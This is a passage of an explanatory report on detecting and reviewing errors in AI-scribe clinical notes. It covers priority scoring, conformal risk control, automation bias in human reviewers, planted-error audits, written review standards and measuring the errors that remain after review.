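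The order can stay the same even if the estimates are far off. The diagnosis would rank above the dose only if its severity were above 57 instead of 5. The last two flags have such close scores that a small change in any number could swap them, but it matters little which one a person reads first.

After one review, the allergy conflict still has an expected harm of 18, because the reviewer misses 30% of errors. If a colleague missed errors independently of the first reviewer, the colleague's review would have a priority of 18 × 0.7 = 12.6, well above that of the diagnosis. The best use of the third minute may therefore be to have the colleague read the allergy flag.

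If q is the same for every flag, it doesn't affect the order. It matters when some errors are harder to spot than others, and the evidence on how often reviewers catch errors shows large differences. The team can estimate t from computer logs if it checks what the logs record. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, the average time to complete a patient's handover document ranged from 1.2 to 2.5 minutes across three Taiwanese hospitals. The published times for the model's drafting and the nurse's review are in the same ratio for every hospital and shift, so they were probably calculated from the total and are weak evidence of how long the review took.

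The formula treats the time needed to review each flag as independent, but opening a note and finding the right passage may take longer than judging one more flag in it. Reviewing all the serious flags in a note together is therefore more efficient than switching between patients. The formula also leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by "correcting" a true statement, which matters most when p is low and s is high. For example, changing a correct dose could be worse than not reviewing it.

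### Thresholds, quotas and mandatory review

Once the flags have priorities, the team can decide how far down the list to review. With a fixed threshold, people review every flag whose priority is above a set value, which is the harm that a minute of the reviewer's time could prevent elsewhere. If a clinician could prevent 5 units of harm a minute by doing other work, flags below 5 are not worth reviewing. The same flag gets the same treatment every day, but the workload varies. If an update to the scribe triples the number of flags above the threshold, 40 minutes of review becomes two hours, and reviewers who have to hurry will catch fewer errors.

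A daily quota keeps the workload constant instead. The reviewer works down the list from the top for 60 minutes. The reviewer may get to flags that hardly matter on a quiet day, but on the day after the bad update, an hour's worth of serious flags would go unread, and their notes would go out with no sign that anything was wrong.

Under mandatory review, a person checks every statement in a named class whatever its score, as Huang describes for children's doses and cancer recommendations. This protects against a p that is far too low, for example because the model makes a new kind of mistake that no check was built to find. It takes a lot of reviewers' time to find few errors when most statements in the class are correct, and a long list of classes would soon mean reviewing almost everything.

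These rules work best together. A team can require review for a few classes, apply a threshold to the rest, and treat the quota as an alarm. If reviewers don't have time to check every flag above the threshold, the software should hold back the unread notes, or the team should stop using the scribe until someone finds the cause.

The review workload should include everything that people read. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes triage in which the software releases a case, flags it for urgent review or defers it for standard review. The paper counts both flagged and deferred cases as human review. Counting only one of these groups would overstate how many cases the software handles without human review.

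### Escalating when two checks disagree

Another way to choose cases is to send people the ones on which two different checks disagree. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) presents CHECK, a system built to do this when testing answers about clinical trials.

In one of its checks, a language model judges whether a database of trial summaries supports an answer and, separately, whether the database contradicts it. If the database does neither, the result is a coverage gap. The other check is a classifier that uses the probabilities several language models give to each word of the answer, without consulting the database. The models tend to give similar, confident probabilities to true statements and scattered or uncertain probabilities to invented ones.

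| Database | Classifier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | CHECK accepts the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | CHECK marks it as a hallucination |
| Hallucination | Fact | A person reviews it |
| Fact | Hallucination | A person reviews it |
| Coverage gap | Either | The classifier gives a provisional verdict and a person confirms it |

Each disagreement suggests a different fault. If the database contradicts an answer that all the models rate as probable, they may have learned the same falsehood in training. If the database supports an answer that the classifier rates as doubtful, the fault may lie in the reasoning.

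In tests, the classifier's AUC was 0.95 on clinical trials and 0.96 on descriptions of diseases. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen fact, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. The trial result may be partly due to the training data. Most of the facts came from answers written with a full summary of the trial, and many of the hallucinations came from answers written with only its title, so the classifier may have learned to tell those two kinds of answer apart.

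Evidence for the escalation rule is thin. People reviewed only 20 coverage gaps, the ten that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinations and the ten it rated least likely, and found that the classifier was wrong about one. Extreme cases are the easiest to classify, and the study gives no results for the two kinds of disagreement.

The study's best-known result, which is unrelated to escalation, is that hallucinations fell from 31% to 0.3% when Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues gave the answering model the curated summary of the trial instead of its title. The same summaries were also the standard for judging the answers, and the same model, Llama 3.3-70B, wrote the summaries, gave the answers and judged them. The fall shows the value of a good source, but it is not evidence that the system finds errors.

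The classifier's scores did help sort exam questions by difficulty. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues ranked GPT-4o's answers to US medical licensing exam questions by their probability of being hallucinations. More than 96% of answers in the lowest-risk 30% were correct, compared with 70% to 87% in the highest-risk 40%. Having GPT-4o answer each question in that 40% twelve times and using the majority answer raised its overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%. The result supports using such scores to direct extra effort, but it doesn't measure what a human reviewer would add, because no person took part.

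The number of cases the rule sends to people depends mainly on the database. For answers written from the trial's title, 29% were coverage gaps, which would send about 435 of 1,500 answers to reviewers before counting any disagreements. For answers written from the summary, only 2% were coverage gaps, or about 30 of 1,500. The published rules also don't cover the rare cases where the database both supports and contradicts an answer, and these should go to a person too.

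A hospital could apply the same idea to a SNOMED CT comparison and a language model that reads the transcript. If the codes conflict but the model finds support for the statement, the cause may be a linking error or a real mistake that the model missed. CHECK does not account for severity, so disagreement is best used to raise p, not to determine the whole ranking. This rule also never sends a statement for review when both checks wrongly accept it.

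### Guarantees from selective prediction and conformal methods

Statisticians have studied a similar choice for decades under the name selective prediction, in which a model answers some questions and declines others. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when to decline by weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for not answering. In a clinical check, declining means sending the note to a person.

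Coverage is the share of cases a system handles without a person, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. Plotting one against the other shows how much human review a lower error rate would require. However, the error rate on past cases does not guarantee the error rate on new ones.

Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, does provide a guarantee. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, it keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below a chosen limit, α. The loss must have a maximum, and it must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. For clinical notes, the procedure could run as follows:

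1. People review n notes in full, including the parts without flags.
2. For each possible threshold, the team counts the notes that contain a major error and that the software would have released unread.
3. It adds 1 to the count and divides by n + 1.
4. It chooses the most lenient threshold for which the result is no more than α.

With 999 reviewed notes and a limit of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 notes with a major error, because (19 + 1) / 1,000 = 2%. If the limit were one such note in 1,000, the threshold could not let through any of them. With fewer reviewed notes, no threshold could guarantee that limit, and people would have to read everything. Guarantees about rare, severe errors therefore require reviewing many notes first.

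The limit applies to all notes, not only those the software releases. If the software releases half of them, an overall limit of 2% allows a 4% error rate among the released notes, which nobody checks. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe use requires controlling the hallucination rate among accepted answers. The paper sets its thresholds on separate test data but does not claim a conformal guarantee.

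The guarantee is also an average across the hospital, so it can hold even if the software releases far more errors on the children's ward than elsewhere. A team that wants a separate guarantee for children has to review enough children's notes to calculate a separate threshold.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new note could just as well have been one of the reviewed ones. A new version of the scribe, a new clinic or a change in the patients can break this assumption. Suppose 5% of notes contain a major error and the software releases 40% of those, so that 2% of all notes go out with one. If an update raises the share of notes with a major error to 10% and the software still releases 40% of them, 4% of all notes will go out with one, and the 2% guarantee no longer holds even though the threshold hasn't changed. The team should also count whole notes rather than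 sentences, because a confused transcript can cause several errors in one note, which means sentences from different notes aren't exchangeable.

Some methods drop this assumption and adjust the threshold as results arrive. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes an algorithm that limits the error rate among answered cases even if the data change in the worst possible way. The algorithm still requires feedback on whether its answers were right. In a hospital, nobody finds out about most errors in released notes, so people would have to keep auditing some of those notes.

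A related method changes a doubtful claim instead of sending it to a person. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* summarises this method, from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), which makes the claim less specific until it meets the required level of reliability. SNOMED CT's hierarchy could supply the steps, for example from "viral bronchitis" to "bronchitis". This would suit statements that are more specific than the source, but it would be dangerous for an allergy or a dose, where the reader needs the detail.

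### Removing the task instead of reviewing it

Sometimes the best way to deal with a flag is to stop the model from writing that kind of statement. In the Taiwanese nursing system, for example, developers replaced model-generated vital signs with values copied from the record.

The developers had first tried two other safeguards. They rewrote the prompts so that the model could only summarise or rearrange its input, without adding new values, and they required a nurse to review and confirm every document. Even together, these did not reduce the risk enough for them. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, still summarises radiology and examination reports, where they thought it was more reliable.

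The formula helps explain the decision. Reviewing a statement takes t minutes each time and removes only the share q of its expected harm, so if q is 0.7, 30% of the harm remains. Copying the value from the record takes no reviewer time and reduces the chance of an invented number to almost zero. Errors already in the record remain, but the model would have repeated those anyway.

The study did not measure how often the model invented a value or how often nurses missed one, so the decision rests on the developers' judgement. Nurses changed the model's drafts in 51% to 86% of documents, depending on the hospital, shift and month, but the logs do not show how many changes corrected errors. One hospital's counts of revised documents are also identical in October and November for all three shifts, which suggests a mistake in the data.

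The same approach could work wherever a reliable value already exists in a structured field. The hospital's registration system has the patient's name and sex, and its prescribing system has current doses. If the scribe in the telephone example had copied the ramipril entry from the patient's prescriptions, it could not have written 50 mg unless that dose was in the prescription. The model is still needed to record what the patient says during the visit, such as a new symptom or an allergy that nobody has recorded, and those statements still need to be checked against the transcript.

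## How well people find the errors sent to them

Human review of flagged output prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the error. The priority-scoring examples assumed that reviewers catch 70% of errors. When researchers planted mistakes in AI drafts, doctors often caught a much smaller share.

### Errors that doctors left in AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, PcMED Project's summary of the study. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician fixed all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that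 they were safe to use.

With a catch rate of one-third, reviewing the allergy flag from the earlier example would leave about 40 of its 60 units of expected harm, instead of 18. But the physicians in this study read whole drafts without flags showing where a mistake might be, so the result is a better guide to how well people find errors in unflagged text than to how well they judge a flagged statement.

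People also miss errors when their only task is to find them. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared two residents, who are doctors in specialist training, with the language model DeepSeek-R1 at finding errors in emergency radiology reports. One resident found 25% of the critical omissions and the other found 50%, and each found 33% of the other errors. The model found 100% of the critical omissions and 92% of the other errors. Two residents are too few to give a reliable rate for doctors in general.

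Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot test of AI-written hospital summaries on 100 admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who read them next found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. The residents had apparently left some errors in, and the senior doctors caught at least some of them.

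Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are often words that make no sense in the sentence, which are probably easier to notice than a wrong but plausible dose. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists worked faster with AI drafts containing planted errors and were just as accurate, though they read only 20 scans.

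*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with a model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, and the researchers concluded that cardiologists usually identify them. But the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it would leave out any hallucinations they missed.

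### Randomised trials with faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that measured this tendency in 44 physicians. Each had completed 20 hours of training that included critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

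Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The faulty advice was wrong in only three of the six cases, so the loss on those three was probably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

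Experience helps people catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

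Readers in these experiments had to form an opinion about a diagnosis. Checking a note against a transcript should be easier, because the answer is usually in the transcript. The experiments also contain far more errors than a working product would. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports another breast imaging study in which the AI was wrong 30% of the time, and lists that error rate among the study's limitations. Readers who see errors that often may become suspicious, but a doctor whose last 50 notes were fine has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

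### Experts, laypeople and models

Medical training makes people more likely to spot a false answer. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 write deliberately hallucinated answers to health questions and mixed them with sound ones. Thirty people with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, and 30 with no background in either, judged 500 answers. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, an average of 2.4 minutes per answer.

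The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones:

| Set of questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA, written by medical experts | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| LiveQA, sent in by the public | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MedicationQA, about drugs | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The GPT-4 column is out of date because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but the human columns are still relevant. About 74% of the answers in the full set were hallucinated, so someone who called every answer false would have been right that often. The experts were right 81%, 59% and 73% of the time on the three sets. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure than accuracy, because calling every answer false would score only about 0.43.

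Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and can't exceed the percentage of cases in which they agree, so a kappa of 0.83 is inconsistent with accuracies of 59% to 81% unless the two figures come from different judgements. The experts said they relied on their own knowledge and on reference works such as UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice. A hospital reviewer also has the transcript, which none of these readers had.

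### Trust in fluent text

AI notes are grammatical and sound confident even when they are wrong, and many researchers suspect that this makes readers less vigilant. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested it directly.

There is better evidence that automation bias increases when output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports. The obvious countermeasure is to show the source passage beside the statement. For the ramipril flag, the screen would show "Ramipril 50 mg" next to the patient's words about taking 5 mg, highlight the two numbers, and link to the surrounding conversation. For an omission, it would show the transcript passage and the section of the note where the fact belongs. No published trial appears to have tested such a screen on AI notes, so the case for it is indirect.

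A model's explanation is a poor substitute for the source. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit physicians got from a model, and that further analysis by the model did not restore that benefit.

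### Treating unflagged text as safe

When a screen highlights three statements, reviewers may assume that the other forty are fine. The best evidence for this effect comes from mammography. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed something. On those 14, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. The AI had marked nothing, and some radiologists seem to have taken that to mean the mammogram was normal.

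One countermeasure is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the flag. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order matters, with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the model's diagnosis first scored 85% on average and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points.

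Participants who saw the model's advice first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The model alone scored 87%, so following its advice would usually help. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen when the advice is wrong, which is when an independent judgement should help most.

The clinicians' answers influenced the model's. When clinicians entered their answers first, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. Software that asks reviewers for a judgement should compute its own beforehand and keep it separate from theirs.

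Asking for the reviewer's judgment first is also difficult with flags, because pointing out a statement suggests that it may be wrong. A team can avoid this on a sample of cases by mixing flagged and unflagged statements without labels. The reviewer judges each statement against the source before the software shows which ones it flagged.

Flags can still help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which gave planted wrong advice on three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numeric rating from three other models with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the case ratings from that of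 the benchmark accuracy.

### Time pressure and false flags

Careful review takes time that AI drafting was supposed to save. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, so a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer correcting an AI reply to a patient than writing one themselves. In an editorial on the Jabbour experiment, Khera and colleagues argue that time pressure probably makes automation bias worse. This is reasonable, but the experiment did not vary the time available.

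Reviewers also spend time on false flags. When Shen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on reports in real use, it found 117 true errors, and 56.5% of its flags were correct, which implies about 90 false flags. People who see many false warnings can start to dismiss every warning, which hospital staff call alert fatigue.

Nobody appears to have measured alert fatigue with flags on AI-written notes. The nearest evidence is about unwanted AI-drafted replies to patients, though ignoring a draft is not the same as dismissing a warning. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), software at a New York health system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that people ignored some drafts because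 they were poor.

The review queue should hold only as many flags as a person can read properly. If a flag takes two minutes and a reviewer has an hour, that means 30 flags. The team can shorten the queue by merging flags that point to the same error and by switching off types that reviewers almost never confirm, unless a missed error of that type could be severe. Reviewers should also be able to mark a flag as false and give the reason in one click, so that the same false flag doesn't come back the next day.

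### Planting known errors

A team can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to some drafts. If it adds 40 over a month and reviewers find 26, the catch rate is 65%, with a plausible range from about 50% to 78%. The team should calculate separate rates for flagged statements, unflagged statements and omissions.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, but no published evaluation appears to have tested this on AI notes. A planted error could end up in the patient's record, so the software must plant errors only in copies, reveal each one as soon as the reviewer finishes, and block the altered copy from the record. Reviewers should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones.

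The errors should also resemble those the scribe actually makes. Anybody would notice a temperature of 13.7°C, so catching it is little evidence that the same person would notice an HbA1c of 7.7% changed to 7.0%.

### When only the instruction changes

Reviewers can also disagree about what an error is. To measure how much this matters, Fox and colleagues took 1,295 possible errors from about a fifth of the notes in their census of AI scribes. They had the same model judge them twice, with the same evidence and settings but different instructions. The model accepted 9.3% as errors under a strict instruction to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction.

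The count rose from about 120 errors to about 1,020 in the same notes. The comparison between products also changed. Under the strict instruction, the share of possible errors that was accepted was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two worst products swapped places.

The share of notes found to contain errors also depended on which model reviewed them. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found at least one error in 54.8% of the sampled notes, and Claude Opus 5 did in 27.8%.

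The reviewers here were models, so the size of the effect does not carry over to people. A model may apply "reject if at all defensible" to every case in the same literal way, while a doctor brings habits and a sense of what matters to patients. The two clinicians who checked the census were more lenient than the models and accepted even the errors the models had rejected. With human reviewers too, an error count means little without the rule used to count the errors, and two reviewers can apply the same rule very differently. Fox and colleagues note that none of the human audits they compared with their own had measured how its review standard affected its results.

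### How far human reviewers agree

Raters can agree very little when the question is vague. PDQI-9 is a widely used scale for rating the qualities of a clinical note. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes, each rated twice, in which the correlation between raters was 0.07 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so the score depended on who was rating and hardly at all on the note.

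Reviewers do better with more specific questions. When a physician graded the severity of 20 missing facts against the written rubric for the census, 70% of the grades matched exactly and the rest were one level apart. On 20 confirmed errors, the same physician agreed with the rubric's grade 16 times and chose a higher one four times. The independent clinician tended to grade lower. Two people are too few to show which of them is typical.

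In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged medical answers from language models. Most panels had five members or fewer, and researchers commonly wrote their own rubrics and often named subjectivity as a limitation. A hospital can't assume that its own reviewers will agree as closely as the panel in such a study, because they will be using different rules.

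### Writing a standard and settling disagreements

A written standard starts with a test that reviewers can apply to a single statement. In the test Fox and colleagues published, reviewers decide whether the statement would give a clinician a meaningfully different picture of the patient than the transcript supports. Invented facts count, and so does overreach, such as presenting a diagnosis as settled when the doctor was still considering it. Because reviewers start from the wording of the note, the test doesn't prompt them to look for missing facts. A hospital should add a second question about whether the note leaves out anything the next clinician would need.

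Examples do more work than definitions, especially borderline ones. For the telephone consultation, a standard could include these rulings:

| Draft | Transcript | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramipril 50 mg | 5 mg daily | Error | A reader could act on the dose |
| Cough since Monday | Three days, said on Thursday | Not an error | Same meaning |
| No fever | Nobody asked | Error | It records an answer that the patient never gave |
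| Chest infection | "It could be a chest infection" | Error | It turns a possibility into a diagnosis |
| Takes a blood pressure tablet | Ramipril 5 mg daily | Omission | The next prescriber needs the drug and dose |

Another hospital might accept "No fever" as a documentation habit. Either ruling works if everyone applies the same one. The standard also needs a "cannot tell" option, because without it reviewers have to give a verdict even when the recording is inaudible.

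Two people should judge a sample of the same statements, without seeing each other's answers, to test whether the standard works. A third person then settles any differences, ideally without knowing who gave which answer. The team should keep the original verdicts, because the final ones don't show how much the two people disagreed. The team adds each ruling on a new kind of case to the standard as a dated example, and rechecks earlier cases if a ruling reverses an old one.

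Some disagreements are about facts. If two reviewers hear different drug names on a recording, a vote won't establish what the patient takes, so someone has to ask the clinician or the patient. Until then, the note should show the drug as unconfirmed.

### Relying on the clinician's signature

In most hospitals and surgeries that use AI scribes, the clinician just reads the draft and signs it. According to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*, the Medical Protection Society tells doctors they are responsible for what transcription software puts in their notes.

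Official guidance also relies on clinicians to check AI output, but it differs on what the check involves. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of such guidance, found one document that requires the clinician to confirm that the content is "true, accurate, and complete". Another makes the clinician responsible for its "quality and accuracy", and Manitoba's medical regulator wants doctors to "verify and validate" it. Only the first phrase clearly covers omissions.

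*From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use scribes, argues that a signature protects patients only if the reviewer is competent to review and actually does so. Studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time saved and doctors' workload, which don't show whether either condition is met.

In a survey of British GPs reported in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 scribe users reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of documents. While 41% corrected nearly all their documents, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. A doctor who rarely corrects anything may have a good scribe or may not be reading closely. The survey doesn't show which, and GPs can't report errors they missed.

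Several patients noticed errors that a health professional had missed, according to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026). One of them, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. The report draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts that people sent in.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases. One note dropped "null" from a test result of "null demyelination", so the patient appeared to have the kind of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. Another recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Comparing the notes with their sources could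 in principle flag all three errors, but catching the omission would require checking that each instruction in the transcript appears in the note.

People chose to send in these accounts, so they show that errors remain in signed notes but not how often. Healthwatch England points out that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes. Patients cannot be relied on to catch these errors. Of the 2,795 people in the poll with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their appointments may not have involved one.

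In the same poll, 69% of respondents said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content. Healthwatch England wants regulators to agree national standards that cover clinicians' duty to check summaries and how they should check them.

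## Measuring whether the combined check works

A hospital may know how many flags its software raised and how many its reviewers confirmed without knowing how many serious errors remained in its finished notes. To find out, it needs a test set in which people have checked all the text for errors, and then regular audits of the notes that the software did not flag.

### Reading real notes in full

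The test set should start with a random sample of real output. Two people compare each note with its transcript, in both directions, and record the type, severity and position of every error. They should not see the software's flags, which would tend to steer them toward the errors it finds and make its sensitivity look too high. The census of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues has a similar limit. Errors missed by all twelve of their searches could not be counted, so they treat their rates as minimums.

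Finding serious errors by full reading takes a lot of work because they are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the research papers they discussed, without help from a detector, and found 20 hallucinations, about one per 58 reviews. If 2% of clinical notes contain a serious error, a team would have to read about 5,000 notes to find 100 that do.

A handful of errors is too few to measure a check's sensitivity precisely. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports on an automatic judge that caught all six medical answers a majority of clinicians rated unsafe. The plausible range for its sensitivity was still 61% to 100%. For a check that catches 60 of 100 errors, the range is narrower, at 50% to 69%.

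The team should also decide in advance what counts as one error. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) give an example where the same detector prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks errors by character, word, named item or sentence.

### Adding planted errors

The team plants errors of types that are too rare to collect. It fully corrects a real note, copies it, and changes one thing in the copy, such as the ramipril dose or which person has diabetes. It records the type and severity of each change, and keeps the corrected originals to measure how often the software flags notes that have no errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also plants errors, because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label.

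Omissions are the hardest errors to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact remained in another form or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place, so a set of complete omissions over-represents facts stated only once.

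A test set made only of planted errors can mislead, because the altered wording may reveal the errors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured this with a score that only compares the words in the false and correct answers. The score reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a general set of hallucinations, and 0.71 on MedHallu, a medical one. On RAGTruth, where models wrote freely and experts labelled the errors afterwards, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is about chance. Most of those methods look for signs of error inside the model, so the result doesn't apply to terminology checks. But any team can run a similar control by testing whether a simple word-counting program can separate the altered notes from the originals. If it can, the planted errors are too easy to detect.

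Planted notes also have unusually few errors besides the planted ones. This helps explain why the step-by-step omission check by Fox and colleagues raised so many more false alarms on real scribe notes. Because real notes are incomplete in many places, the check judged an average of 2.0 facts to be missing from each one, compared with 1.1 from each planted note.

The overall sensitivity depends on the mix of errors the team plants. Suppose the software catches 90% of wrong doses and 20% of omissions. It would catch 55% of errors in a planted set split evenly between the two, but only 27% in use if real errors are 10% wrong doses and 90% omissions. Planted errors are therefore best for measuring sensitivity to each type, while the real notes show how common each type is and how many false flags to expect.

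### What to measure at each step

| Step | Measures |
|---|---|
| Code look-up | Share of invalid and retired codes flagged; share of valid codes flagged by mistake |
| Entity linking | Share of terms with the right concept and context; share of statements not checked |
| Comparison and rules | Sensitivity at each level of severity; false flags per note |
| Ranking | Share of the flagged harm that reviewers reach in the time they have |
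| Human review | Share of flagged errors corrected; minutes per note; true statements made false |
| Whole procedure | Harm remaining per 1,000 notes; total reviewer minutes |

A flag should count as a catch only if it points to the actual error. When Fox and colleagues tested the step-by-step check on real notes, it flagged 45 of 87 notes with a verified omission (52%), but named that omission in only 34 (39%). The count of 34 is approximate because the researchers matched the facts by wording.

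Reviewing time is easier to plan from the number of false flags per note than from a percentage. If each note has one false flag and each flag takes a minute to check, reviewers spend almost 17 hours on false flags for every 1,000 notes.

Harm remaining is the total severity of the errors still in the notes after review, including any that the reviewers introduced. It can rise even when the number of errors falls. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, planted errors in answers about financial tables and scientific claims, then compared two review queues, each limited to 20% of the answers. One ranked answers by risk alone, while the other also used severity and ease of correction. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unread. After simulated corrections, 88% of the wrong answers were still wrong with the first queue and 72% with the second. Yet the wrong answers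 left unread by the second queue accounted for more of the total severity, by about 12 percentage points, because that queue prioritised wrong numbers, which were easy to correct but had the lowest severity weight.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Of 1,000 notes, 20 contain one serious error each. The checks flag 100 notes, including 12 of the 20, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the notes they read.

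| Review | Serious errors removed | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 100 random notes | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | 18.6 |
| 100 flagged notes | 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 | 11.6 |

Reviewing flagged notes removes six times as many errors as reviewing the same number of randomly selected notes, but more than half of the errors remain. Of these 11.6 errors, 8 are in notes that the software did not flag, and 3.6 are in flagged notes where the reviewer missed them.

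Improving the software's flagging could help more here than improving the human review. Perfect reviewers would still leave the 8 unflagged errors. If the software flagged all 20 errors and reviewers still caught 70%, 6 would remain.

### Auditing notes without flags

In routine use, the team would not know that the total was 20 errors. It can estimate how many the software missed by reading an audit sample of the unflagged notes, for example 90 of the 900.

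A sample of that size can easily contain none of the eight errors. Each faulty note has a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance that all eight are left out is about 0.9⁸, or 43%. This assumes reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch 70%, each error has only a 7% chance of being found, and the chance of finding none rises to about 0.93⁸, or 56%.

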